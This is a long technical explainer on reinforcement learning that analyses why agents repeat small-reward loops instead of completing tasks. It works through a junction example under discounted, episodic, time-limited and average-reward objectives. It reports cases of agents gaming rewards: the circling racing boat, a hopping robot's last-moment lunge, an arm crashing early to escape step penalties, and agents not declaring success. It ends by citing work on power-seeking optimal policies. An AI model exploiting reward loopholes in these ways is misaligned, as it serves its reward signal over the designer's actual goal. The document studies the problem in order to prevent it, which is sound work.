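# Why agents circle for reward instead of reaching the goal, and which objectives encourage it

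## Rewards, cycles and the objectives an agent can be given

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. The agent tries different actions and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Designers usually have a task in mind, such as finishing a race or leaving a maze, and choose rewards they hope will lead the agent to complete it. Sometimes the agent instead learns a short loop of actions that gives a small reward each time, and repeats it without ever finishing the task, even though it could have. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in a racing game that did this.

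Circling is occasionally a malfunction, but it can also be the best available behaviour given the agent's rewards and the rule for adding them up. Whether it is depends on how large the rewards are, how much a delayed reward counts, and whether finishing the task stops further rewards.

### The decision process

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state.

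A household robot, for example, might have the job of loading a dishwasher and starting it. The state is the location of every plate. The robot can put a plate in, take a plate out, or press start. Transitions are mostly predictable, but occasionally a plate slips and stays on the table. The designer might give a reward of 1 for each plate put in, 0 for taking one out, and 10 for pressing start once the table is clear.

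The "Markov" assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. If the robot keeps loading a plate, taking it out and loading it again, it earns the reward each time, because nothing in the state records that the plate has already been rewarded. A designer who wants to reward each plate only once has to add that record to the state.

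A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, either by fixing one action or by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. The value of a state under a policy is the reward the agent would receive from that state onwards by following the policy, averaged over all chance events. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a task episodic if the interaction stops once the agent enters a terminal state. One run from start to finish is an episode. Its length can vary with what the agent does. In Murphy's example, a conversation with a chatbot, the length depends on the replies of both sides. When an episode ends, a new one begins from a fresh starting state. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that reward in the new episode does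 not count towards behaviour in the old one. A robot that starts the dishwasher quickly will get to the next load sooner, but that does not count towards its objective.

A continuing task never ends. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start, and all later reward still counts.

### Four ways of adding up rewards

The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and E[…] denotes an expected value. The obvious objective is the sum of all the rewards, but over an endless run that sum can be infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that nobody can rank two policies whose totals are both infinite. Common objectives differ mainly in how they keep the total finite.

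**The discounted objective** shrinks each reward according to its delay:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The discount factor, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Discounting also favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the discounted objective as the most popular in reinforcement learning, and researchers apply it to tasks with and without endings.

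**The average-reward objective** is reward per step over an unlimited run:

lim (1/n) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁], as n grows without bound

The operations researcher Ronald Howard studied average reward per step in 1960 as a way to avoid infinite totals. It suits processes with no natural end, such as running a chemical plant, and Murphy gives it as the replacement for the sum of rewards in continuing tasks.

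**The undiscounted episodic objective** keeps the plain sum and relies on the episode to end:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)]

T is the step at which the agent enters a terminal state. Board games are the textbook case. In the chess example from McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), the only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. T depends on the policy, so the agent partly controls how many rewards its total includes. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) covers endings of this kind and assumes throughout that the episode eventually ends with probability one. A policy that circles forever breaks that assumption, and the sum of its rewards is then no longer guaranteed to be finite.

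**The time-limited objective** fixes the number of steps, T, in advance:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) · r_(T−1)]

The sum has at most T terms, so γ can be 1. An episode may still end earlier if the agent reaches a terminal state. Researchers commonly train simulated robots this way. For example, the benchmark comparison in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) stops episodes after 1,000 steps, or after 50 in one arm-reaching task.

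Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit that look identical in code. One is part of the task, like the final whistle in a football match. The other is a convenience for training. For example, a designer who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may still reset it often so that it meets a variety of situations. In the second case, the learner's estimate of the value of the state at the cut-off should still include the rewards that would have followed.

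If the time limit is part of the task, the state should include the time remaining. "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" illustrates this with a two-state example. In the starting state, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to the other state for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it receives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time remaining can't carry out that plan, and if the episode has more than one step, it does best to stay in the starting state.

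### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. Suppose that rewards are not discounted, but that after every step the process stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent collects r₀ for certain, r₁ only if the process continues after the first step, which has probability γ, r₂ only if it continues after the first two, which has probability γ², and so on. The expected undiscounted sum is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted objective.

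Ribera Borrell and colleagues give a short proof that the discounted sum over an endless run equals the undiscounted sum up to a random stopping time, an observation they trace back to Derman in 1970. The stopping time has a geometric distribution, which means the run has the same chance of stopping at every step. The expected number of rewards collected before the stop is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. In an example of Murphy's, γ = 0.95 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the expected time is 20 steps, or two seconds.

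So choosing γ amounts to assuming how long the process will last, and the usual choices look odd when read that way. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process, sampled once an hour, that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is about 175,000 steps, which puts γ at roughly 0.999998. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 for such a plant is acting as if it would close, on average, in about four days, though often nobody believes this. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments where discounting is a real feature, for example because of interest rates or because someone may switch the machine off, from environments where the designer adds a discount factor that the problem does not contain.

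The equivalence holds only for expected values. One run with random stopping might end after three steps and another after four hundred, so the totals of individual runs vary with the stopping time, while discounted totals do not. The equivalence also requires the chance of stopping to be the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a single constant γ misdescribes the risk if a robot is more likely to break down on the stairs than in the corridor.

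An agent heading for a goal faces the same chance of stopping as one that is circling. Discounting makes both a distant goal and later laps of a loop count for less.

### Cycles, and what an ending costs

A cycle is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to an earlier state, so it can repeat the sequence. Staying put counts as a cycle of one step. A cycle is positive if its total reward per lap, or its expected total where chance plays a part, is greater than zero. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a study of agents that learn from a person pressing reward keys. Their definition requires only that the agent return to a similar state.

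The dishwasher robot has a positive cycle because it gets a reward of 0 for taking a plate out and 1 for putting it back. If the designer changes the reward for taking a plate out to −1, the cycle adds up to zero, and at −2 the total is negative. The reward for loading a plate is the same in all three versions, so it is better to look for positive cycles by adding up the rewards over a whole cycle than by looking at single rewards.

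*ViStep-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on long visual tasks, builds on this idea. It calls a reward for progress "loop-neutral" if it sums to zero over every sequence that ends where it began, so that losing progress and regaining it earns nothing. A reward equal to the agent's current progress, given at every step, is not loop-neutral because an agent that stops halfway collects the halfway reward again and again. The paper adds that any reward that is not loop-neutral rewards repeating some cycle, which is slightly too strong. A fixed penalty of 1 per step is not loop-neutral either, but it gives every cycle a negative total. The danger comes from cycles whose total reward is positive.

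An agent that never reaches a terminal state must end up in a cycle if there are finitely many states, chance plays no part, and the policy always takes the same action in the same state. The agent eventually runs out of new states and has to return to one it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself exactly. The interesting question is therefore how much reward the cycle gives compared with finishing.

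Reaching a goal that ends the task gives the agent one reward and rules out any more, while a positive cycle keeps giving reward for as long as further rewards count towards the objective. In the usual formal treatment, which Murphy describes, a terminal state leads only back to itself, with a reward of zero. An agent that finishes the task therefore receives a last reward followed by zeros forever, which must be weighed against the rewards from a positive cycle. The goal doesn't have this disadvantage in a continuing task, where reaching it leads back to the start and to more reward, so that the route from start to goal and back is itself a cycle.

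### Optimal, learned, wanted

When an agent circles, there are three different things to ask about it, and accounts of these cases often run them together.

Anyone who knows the states, transitions and rewards can in principle calculate whether the loop is optimal for the stated objective. The calculation compares the value of looping with the value of every other policy and involves no learning.

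A learning algorithm can learn only from rewards it has encountered. If the dishwasher robot never happens to take a plate out, it has no evidence that the loop exists, however much reward the loop would give. A learner can also settle into a loop that is worse than finishing, because it encountered the loop's small rewards early and the goal's large one rarely or never. We therefore can't conclude that circling is optimal because an agent circles, or that the rewards are sound because it finishes.

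Knox and Stone call a policy "MDP optimal" if it scores highest on the objective the agent learns from, and "task optimal" if it does best at the task the trainer had in mind. The two can differ, and many agents in their experiments do well by one standard and badly by the other. Some loops, though, are what the designer wanted. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020), a survey, includes problems made up entirely of loops in its list of the field's usual tests. In one of them, a robot whose job is to make round trips chooses between a five-state trip to the printer, for a reward of 5, and a ten-state trip to the mail room, for a reward of 20.

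The remedy depends on whether the unwanted loop is optimal. If it is, a better learning algorithm will only find it sooner and stick to it more reliably, so the designer has to change the rewards, the objective or the rule for when an episode ends. If the loop is not optimal and the learner has merely got stuck in it, those may be fine as they are, and the designer needs to improve how the agent explores.

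## A loop against a goal: one small example under every objective

An agent stands at a junction with two roads. One leads to the goal in six steps, where the agent receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. The other is a loop that returns to the junction in four steps and gives a reward of 1 on the last step. No other step gives a reward, nothing happens by chance, and the agent can switch roads only at the junction. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal.

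Looping is the better choice under several of the common objectives, even though reaching the goal gives as much reward as ten laps and takes only as long as one and a half.

### Discounted reward

The first step's reward counts in full. The goal's reward comes on the sixth step, so its weight is γ⁵, and going straight there is worth 10γ⁵. Looping pays 1 on the fourth step, the eighth, the twelfth and so on, which adds up to

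γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + … = γ³/(1 − γ⁴)

The agent's best plan is either to leave for the goal at once or to loop forever. It never needs to consider running a few laps before leaving, because each lap returns it to the junction with the same choice. If one lap was worth the delay, the next one is too.

The same sums work for any goal reward R at distance d and any lap reward r on a loop of length L. The goal wins when R · γ^(d−1) is greater than r · γ^(L−1)/(1 − γ^L), which rearranges to

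(R/r) · γ^(d−L) · (1 − γ^L) > 1

R/r is the number of laps the goal is worth. The factor γ^(d−L) adjusts for the goal's reward arriving later than the first lap's. The factor 1 − γ^L is the share of the loop's total value that comes from the first lap. It shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, because later laps then count almost as much as the first.

With the example's numbers, the condition is 10γ²(1 − γ⁴) > 1, which holds when γ is between about 0.318 and about 0.972. The goal wins in that range, and the loop wins below and above it.

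| γ | Straight to the goal | Looping forever | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.027 | Loop |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.133 | Goal |
| 0.9 | 5.90 | 2.12 | Goal |
| 0.95 | 7.74 | 4.62 | Goal |
| 0.98 | 9.04 | 12.12 | Loop |

The upper threshold, 0.972, is the one most people would expect. If γ is the chance of continuing after each step, the process at this threshold lasts about 36 steps on average, enough for nine laps. With a higher γ, the expected laps are worth more than the goal.

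This threshold falls inside the range researchers normally use, which *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) gives as 0.9 to 0.99. The paper trains agents to trace nerve pathways through brain scans, and its search over settings mostly picked much lower discount factors, from 0.5 to 0.85. One explanation it offers is that low discount factors discourage looping. An agent could collect more reward by circling in the brain's white matter than by reaching the grey matter, but to turn round it has to move against the local direction of the fibres for a while, and it loses reward by doing so. With a low discount factor, that immediate loss may outweigh the later gains. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, but it is what one would expect from the upper threshold.

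The lower threshold is more surprising, since a short-sighted agent gives little weight to distant laps. It loops because the first lap's reward comes two steps sooner than the goal's. At γ = 0.3, a delay of two steps multiplies a reward by 0.09, so the goal's 10 counts for 0.9 against the lap's 1. All the later laps together add less than 1% to the value of the loop. The agent takes the nearest reward, returns to the junction, and does the same again. If the goal were four steps away instead of six, the lower range would disappear, and the agent would choose the goal at every γ up to about 0.974.

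*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures how far ahead an agent looks by the number of steps that carry half of the total weight. At γ = 0.95 that is 13 or 14 steps, and Hutter's rule of thumb is that such an agent can't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. For any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. If the goal in the example were 60 steps away, no discount factor would favour it. Any γ high enough to give the goal meaningful weight would also make the loop too valuable. The goal's reward would have to be worth at least 39 laps before any γ worked.

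Discounting can make an agent circle even when no loop gives a reward. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only costs. A robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the walk costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also stay at position 0 by pushing against the wall, which costs 1 per step. Without discounting, pushing forever has infinite cost. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it costs only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the walk costs 11.4, so the optimal plan is to stay at the wall forever. The walk becomes the better plan only when γ is above about 0.916.

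Raising γ towards 1 fixes the problem in that example, but at the junction it brings the problem back, because the loop there has a positive total. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 1966 result by Smallwood that covers both cases. The range of discount factors always divides into a finite number of intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it, and the same policy can be optimal in two separate intervals. So a designer whose agent reaches the goal at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 can't assume it will at γ = 0.99.

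### The plain sum until the episode ends

Without discounting, going straight to the goal earns 10, while the total reward from looping has no limit. Eleven laps earn more than the goal. If the designer raises the goal's reward to a million, a million and one laps earn more, so no finite reward can make finishing optimal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses the same fact in its analysis of rewards learned from human judgements. If some loop has a positive total reward, the optimal policy never terminates, because it can collect infinite value.

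The theory of shortest paths has a condition that rules this out. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, consider an agent that must reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost, where chance may affect each move and some steps may have negative costs, which amount to rewards. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise. They then make two main assumptions:

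- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has an infinite total cost from at least one starting state.

Given these assumptions, and a technical one that always holds if the agent has finitely many actions, they prove that some optimal policy is proper. The agent can therefore minimise its total cost with a policy that reaches the destination.

If chance plays no part, the second assumption requires every cycle that avoids the destination to have a positive total cost. Cost is the negative of reward, so every such lap must lose reward. The lap at the junction gains 1, so the guarantee does not hold.

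The condition applies to whole cycles, so designers have a fair amount of freedom in setting the rewards for individual steps. Eaton and Zadeh, who first studied the problem as one of chasing a moving target, required every step to have a negative reward. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow individual steps to have positive rewards. The designer of the junction could keep the reward of 1 at the end of the lap, as long as the penalties on the other three steps added up to more than 1.

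Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, reduce the question to a single state in which the agent can stay, at a cost of *a* each time, or leave for the goal, at a cost of *b*. Whatever *b* is, staying forever is optimal if *a* is negative and leaving is optimal if *a* is positive. The value of *b* matters only when *a* is exactly zero, and in that case some standard algorithms can settle on the wrong answer. So a tiny change in the cost of staying can matter more than any change in the cost of reaching the goal.

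### A time limit

A limit of T steps caps the total reward from looping. If the agent can't see how much time is left, the junction looks the same on every visit, so a deterministic policy either leaves at once or never leaves. Leaving gives a total reward of 10. Looping also gives 10 when T is between 40 and 43, but it gives 11 at T = 44 and remains the better choice for any longer limit. Choosing at random doesn't help: at T = 100, looping gives 25, while an agent that leaves with a probability of 5% on each visit averages about 20.8.

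An agent that can see the clock does better than either fixed policy. It loops for as long as it can still reach the goal in time, then leaves. At T = 100, it runs 23 laps in 92 steps and reaches the goal in 6 more, for a total of 33. Looping first is worthwhile as soon as there is time for a single lap. At T = 10, one lap and the goal give a total of 11. Someone who checks only whether the agent reached the goal would count the T = 100 run as a success, even though the agent spent 92 of its 98 steps looping.

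Pardo and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in simulated robots. When they told a one-legged hopping robot how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, gaining a little distance from a fall that would have ended its run if it had come earlier. They call this a "photo finish". One robot that was not told the time left, trained with γ = 1, learned a positive cycle one step long, standing still to collect the task's bonus for staying upright.

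Discounting can remove the delay. A lap before leaving adds γ³ to the total and multiplies the value of the trip to the goal by γ⁴. The lap is worth taking under exactly the condition that makes endless looping better than the goal, so the same two thresholds apply. At γ = 0.95, an agent that sees the clock goes straight to the goal, however long the limit, while at γ = 0.99 it loops until it has just enough time left to reach the goal.

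Without discounting, a longer time limit only makes the agent finish later, and with no limit there is no last moment at which to finish. In a starker example from Hutter, an agent may claim a reward once, at any step. The reward is (k − 1)/k if the agent claims it at step k, so waiting always increases it slightly. For any finite lifetime, the best plan is to claim it on the last step. An agent that applies the same reasoning to an unlimited lifetime waits forever and gets nothing. The agent at the junction does collect a reward on every lap, but its looping is no more useful to the designer than waiting forever.

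### Reward per step, and a goal that restarts the task

Under the average-reward objective, the loop earns 1 every four steps, or 0.25 per step. The trip to the goal earns 10 once and nothing afterwards, so its average over n steps is 10/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. The same would happen with a goal reward of a million. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if every policy eventually ends the episode, they all have an average of zero and the objective can't be used to rank them. At the junction, the loop is the only policy that never ends the episode, and its average of 0.25 makes it optimal.

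If the goal restarts the task instead, the path to it is also a cycle, with six steps and a reward of 10. That is about 1.67 per step, nearly seven times what the loop earns. Any goal reward above 1.5 would be enough to beat the loop. If the return to the start takes a step of its own, as in the model that Dewanto and Gallagher describe, the reward per step is 10/7, or about 1.43, which is still far more than the loop earns. The general theory of average reward starts from comparing cycles by their reward per step.

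A restart makes just as much difference under discounting. If the task ends at the goal, then at γ = 0.99 the goal is worth 9.51 and the loop 24.62. With a restart, the agent can collect the goal's reward every six steps, which is worth 10γ⁵/(1 − γ⁶), or about 162.5, while the loop is still worth 24.62. Heading for the goal is now the better plan, even though the rewards and discount factor are the same. Knox and Stone made the same change in experiments with human trainers.

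The restart removes the upper threshold, so the goal now wins at every γ above about 0.318. The lower threshold barely changes, because an agent that discounts steeply enough to prefer a reward of 1 in four steps to a reward of 10 in six gives very little weight to another 10 six steps after that.

Restarting can also change which route to the goal is best. Suppose a second route takes five steps and the agent arrives with 9 instead of 10. The six-step route is better for a single run, but with restarts the five-step route is better because it earns 1.8 per step against 1.67. Georgiev and colleagues work out when the single-run and restarting versions of a task have the same best route, using costs and a bonus for reaching the goal. The bonus must be large enough that reaching the goal beats the best cycle that avoids it. It must also stay within limits that depend on the lengths and costs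 of the alternative routes, because too large a bonus makes the agent prefer a short, high-cost route that returns it to the bonus sooner.

### A cost for every step

A common way to make an agent hurry is to subtract a small penalty, c, from its reward at every step. A lap at the junction is then worth 1 − 4c and the trip to the goal 10 − 6c. When c is above 0.25, each lap loses reward, and the example meets the condition of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. At c = 0.3, the trip to the goal is worth 8.2, while the total from looping falls without limit. The agent that can see the clock also goes straight to the goal, since a lap on the way would lower its total. At exactly 0.25, a lap adds nothing to the total, so an undiscounted agent is indifferent to how many it runs before leaving.

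Under discounting, the step penalty needed to stop the looping depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, about 0.16 is enough, because finishing spares the agent a long series of future penalties. At γ = 0.3, it takes about 2.8, because penalties more than a few steps away have almost no weight. A step penalty is therefore a much better remedy for looping in patient agents than in short-sighted ones. Under average reward with a restart, it makes no difference, because it lowers the average reward of both cycles by the same amount.

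A well-known side effect of step costs is that they reward ending the episode early, even in failure. If a pit one step from the junction ends the episode with no reward, jumping in is worth −c, and the goal is worth more than that as long as c is below 2. Any c between 0.25 and 2 is therefore safe, provided the agent knows the way to the goal. In most real tasks, a learner starts out by wandering. If c is 0.3 and the learner takes 60 steps to find the goal, the episode is worth −8, against −0.3 for the pit. The goal looks better only once the learner can reach it in 34 steps or fewer, and a learner that has settled on the pit gets little practice at finding the goal.

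The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) use a textbook example to show how the best policy changes with the reward for each step. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth 1 and the other −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. When the reward per step is −0.04, the best policy takes the safer way round to the good exit. Between about −0.43 and −0.09, it takes the shortest route despite the risk of slipping into the bad exit. Below about −1.63, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. If the reward per step is positive, the robot avoids both exits forever.

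Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. In their model, death is equivalent to a reward of zero forever. If all rewards are zero or more, and the agent has some option worth more than zero, it never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to switch the agent from one behaviour to the other. In a task that never ends, the same shift would not change its behaviour.

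Adding a penalty for failure works at the junction, where the agent can reach the goal and a larger penalty makes the pit less attractive. If the agent cannot reach the goal, the single-state example from Bertsekas and Yu applies. Staying incurs a penalty at every step, so no finite penalty for failure can keep an undiscounted agent out of the pit. Similarly, no finite reward could get it to leave a loop that keeps yielding reward.

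*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) describes a related problem. If the agent receives a fixed penalty on entering a dead end, then a state that leads only to the dead end has a cost of the penalty plus one more step, which makes it worse than the dead end itself. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because both costs rise together. The paper's solution is to let the agent give up in any state for the same fixed penalty, once the expected cost of reaching the goal is at least that high. The agent will therefore sometimes stop before reaching the goal, and the designer has to choose the penalty for stopping.

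*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) may contain an example of the side effect. In it, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target without hitting pillars. The reward function subtracts 0.05 per step and another 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and the policy trained without the paper's extra safety term collapsed to a collision rate of 100%. The paper describes this as a failure to learn and does not attribute it to the step penalty. But the collision penalty is no more than the penalty for four ordinary steps, so an arm that hadn't yet learned to reach the target could lose less by crashing early than by continuing, even though it would give up any further reward for progress. In the final version, the arm can pass through a pillar, take the penalty and continue.

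Penalizing only the steps taken after success avoids the problem. *CaPtain* (2026) trains agents that control a robot by writing code and must declare the task finished. In an earlier run, cases where the agent completed the task but did not declare it finished rose to about 20% per round. To fix this, the paper penalizes each physical action after the first moment of success by 0.008 and each request by 0.005, up to a total of 0.45. The penalty doesn't apply before success, so it gives the agent no reason to fail early.

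### All the objectives side by side

The table gives the value of each plan in the junction example. There is no step cost unless the row lists one, and reaching the goal ends the episode unless the row lists a restart.

| Objective | Straight to the goal | Looping throughout | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.027 | Loop |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 5.90 | 2.12 | Goal |
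| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 9.51 | 24.62 | Loop |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99, goal restarts the task | 162.5 | 24.62 | Goal, again and again |
| Undiscounted episodic | 10 | Unlimited | Loop |
| Undiscounted episodic, step cost 0.3 | 8.2 | Falls without limit | Goal |
| Time limit of 100, clock hidden | 10 | 25 | Loop |
| Time limit of 100, clock visible | 10 | 25 | 23 laps, then the goal (33) |
| Average reward per step | 0 | 0.25 | Loop |
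| Average reward per step, goal restarts the task | 1.67 | 0.25 | Goal, again and again |

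## Average reward and the search for the best cycle

An agent that maximises reward per step over an unlimited run is in effect searching for a cycle. In a finite problem with no randomness, every policy ends up repeating a cycle, so its long-run average is that cycle's mean reward, which is the reward for one lap divided by the number of steps in it.

The agent can't do better than its best cycle by mixing cycles or by never settling into one. Any long walk through a finite set of states breaks up into simple cycles, which pass through no state twice, and a leftover path with fewer steps than there are states. Together, the cycles can't average more reward per step than the best simple cycle, and the leftover path adds a limited amount, which doesn't affect the average over an endless run. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same decomposition to prove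 that an optimal cycle always contains an optimal simple cycle. If the goal at the junction restarts the task, for example, an agent that alternates between the loop and the goal earns 11 every ten steps. Its average of 1.1 per step is higher than the loop's 0.25 but lower than the 1.67 from always going to the goal.

So the best long-run average is the highest mean reward of any simple cycle the agent can reach. How far away the cycle is and what happens on the way there don't matter, because one-off losses vanish from the average, as does the reward for a goal that ends the task. An average-reward agent would accept a one-off loss of a million to move from a cycle that yields 0.25 per step to one that yields 0.26, although it would need a hundred million steps to recover the loss.

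### Finding the best cycle

Listing every cycle is impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Karp (1978) found a way to compute the best mean without listing them. Karp's paper minimises the mean cost of a cycle. The version for rewards, which *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) sets out, is

λ = max over v of [ min over l of (Dₙ(v) − Dₗ(v)) / (n − l) ]

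Here λ is the highest mean reward of any cycle, n is the number of states, and l runs from 0 to n − 1. Dₗ(v) is the highest total reward the agent can collect on a walk of exactly l steps from a fixed starting state to state v.

Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C. From A, the agent can only move to B, for a reward of 0. From B, it can return to A for 3 or go on to C for 1. From C, it can move to A for 5 or stay where it is for 1. The best total rewards for walks starting from A are as follows, with a dash where no walk of that length exists.

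| Steps | Ending at A | Ending at B | Ending at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Each row is computed from the one above. For example, the best three-step walk to A goes through C, so its total is the 1 for reaching C in two steps plus the 5 for moving from C to A.

The method then compares the last row with the earlier entries in each column. For A, the gains per extra step are (6 − 0)/3 = 2 and (6 − 3)/1 = 3, and the lower is 2. For B, the only comparison gives (3 − 0)/2 = 1.5, and for C it gives (2 − 1)/1 = 1. The highest of these minimums is 2, so the best cycle averages a reward of 2 per step. To find the cycle, *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025) records which state each entry came from and traces the winning walk backwards. Here the walk is A, B, C, A, which earns a total reward of 6 in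 three steps.

The formula can be proved by first subtracting λ from every reward, so that the best cycle adds up to zero and no cycle adds up to more. A walk of n steps among n states must visit some state twice, so it contains a cycle. Removing that cycle leaves a shorter walk to the same state with at least as much total reward, so the lowest comparison in each column is zero or less. At least one column reaches exactly zero, because the agent can take the best walk to the best cycle and go round it until it has taken n steps. Adding λ back gives the formula.

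The running time of Karp's method grows with the number of states times the number of possible moves, which is fast enough for large problems. *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* (2013) notes that some later algorithms have slightly worse guarantees but are probably faster in practice, because Karp's method always fills in the whole table. All of these algorithms need a complete map of states and rewards, which a learning agent doesn't have.

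### Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality

A policy's long-run average reward is called its gain. Policies with the same gain can differ in the rewards they collect along the way, and the bias measures that difference. The bias is the sum, over an endless run, of each reward minus the gain. If the running total keeps oscillating, the bias is its long-run average.

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example of two loops that both have a gain of 1. The rewards in the first repeat 2, 0, and those in the second repeat 0, 2. The first has a bias of 0.5 and the second −0.5, because the agent receives the reward earlier in the first.

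Gain and bias are also the main parts of a discounted value:

discounted value = gain/(1 − γ) + bias + an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1

The loop at the junction has a gain of 0.25 and a bias of −0.375, which is negative because the reward comes at the end of each lap. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms add up to 24.625, and the exact value is 24.62. Going to a goal that ends the task has a gain of 0 and a bias of 10, and its exact value at γ = 0.99 is 9.51. As γ approaches 1, the loop's first term grows without limit, while the goal's value never exceeds 10. A loop with any positive gain is therefore worth more than a goal that ends the task once γ is close enough to 1, whatever their biases.

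When no cycle has a positive average reward, ranking plans by bias favors the goal again. For example, if the designer removes the reward from the loop, both plans have a gain of 0, but the goal has a bias of 10 and the loop has a bias of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher note that when every policy eventually reaches a final state with zero reward, ranking policies by bias is the same as ranking them by total reward.

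Bias doesn't always favour the fastest route, though. An eight-step route to the same reward of 10 would also have a bias of 10. So would a policy that leaves the unpaid loop with a probability of only 5% on each visit, since it eventually reaches the goal. In 1962 David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard that separates these policies. It requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. He proved that every finite decision process has such a policy, now called Blackwell optimal. It has the highest gain and the highest bias among policies with that gain, and the timing of rewards settles any remaining ties. With the loop unpaid, a Blackwell optimal policy takes the six-step route to the goal at once.

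The critical discount factor is the value above which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. At the original junction, this value is about 0.972, and the policy loops forever. If reaching the goal restarts the task, the value is about 0.318, and the policy heads for the goal every time. Blackwell optimality is a demanding standard for collecting reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what the designer wanted.

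Schneckenreither also calculates the critical discount factor for the robot that chooses between a five-step printer trip for a reward of 5 and a ten-step mail trip for a reward of 20. The mail trip earns 2 per step, twice as much as the printer trip, but discounting makes the agent repeat the printer trip whenever γ is below about 0.803.

According to Dewanto and Gallagher, the critical factor is hard to determine even for someone who knows every transition and reward, and it varies between tasks of the same family. Setting γ very close to 1 is the obvious precaution, but it slows learning and gives good and bad choices nearly equal values. In Schneckenreither's example with two loops, the better first move is worth 100.502 at γ = 0.99 and the worse one 100.482. A learner whose estimates are off by a tenth of a per cent could easily pick the worse move.

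Policy iteration, a classical algorithm associated with Howard, follows the same order of priorities, gain first and bias second. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the algorithm for problems without chance. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes each state's mean payoff and "potential", which correspond to gain and bias. It uses them to improve the policy, then repeats. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the algorithm always stops at an optimal policy, but that its running time can exceed any polynomial in the size of the problem. Karp's method finds the best cycle in polynomial time, so the slowness comes from policy iteration rather than the problem itself.

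### Many cycles and one ending

A goal that ends the task gives the agent one cycle, staying in the terminal state, while the rest of the environment may contain thousands. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how this imbalance affects average-optimal policies, those with the highest possible gain. It describes each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run. When nothing happens by chance, these shares identify the cycle the policy ends up in.

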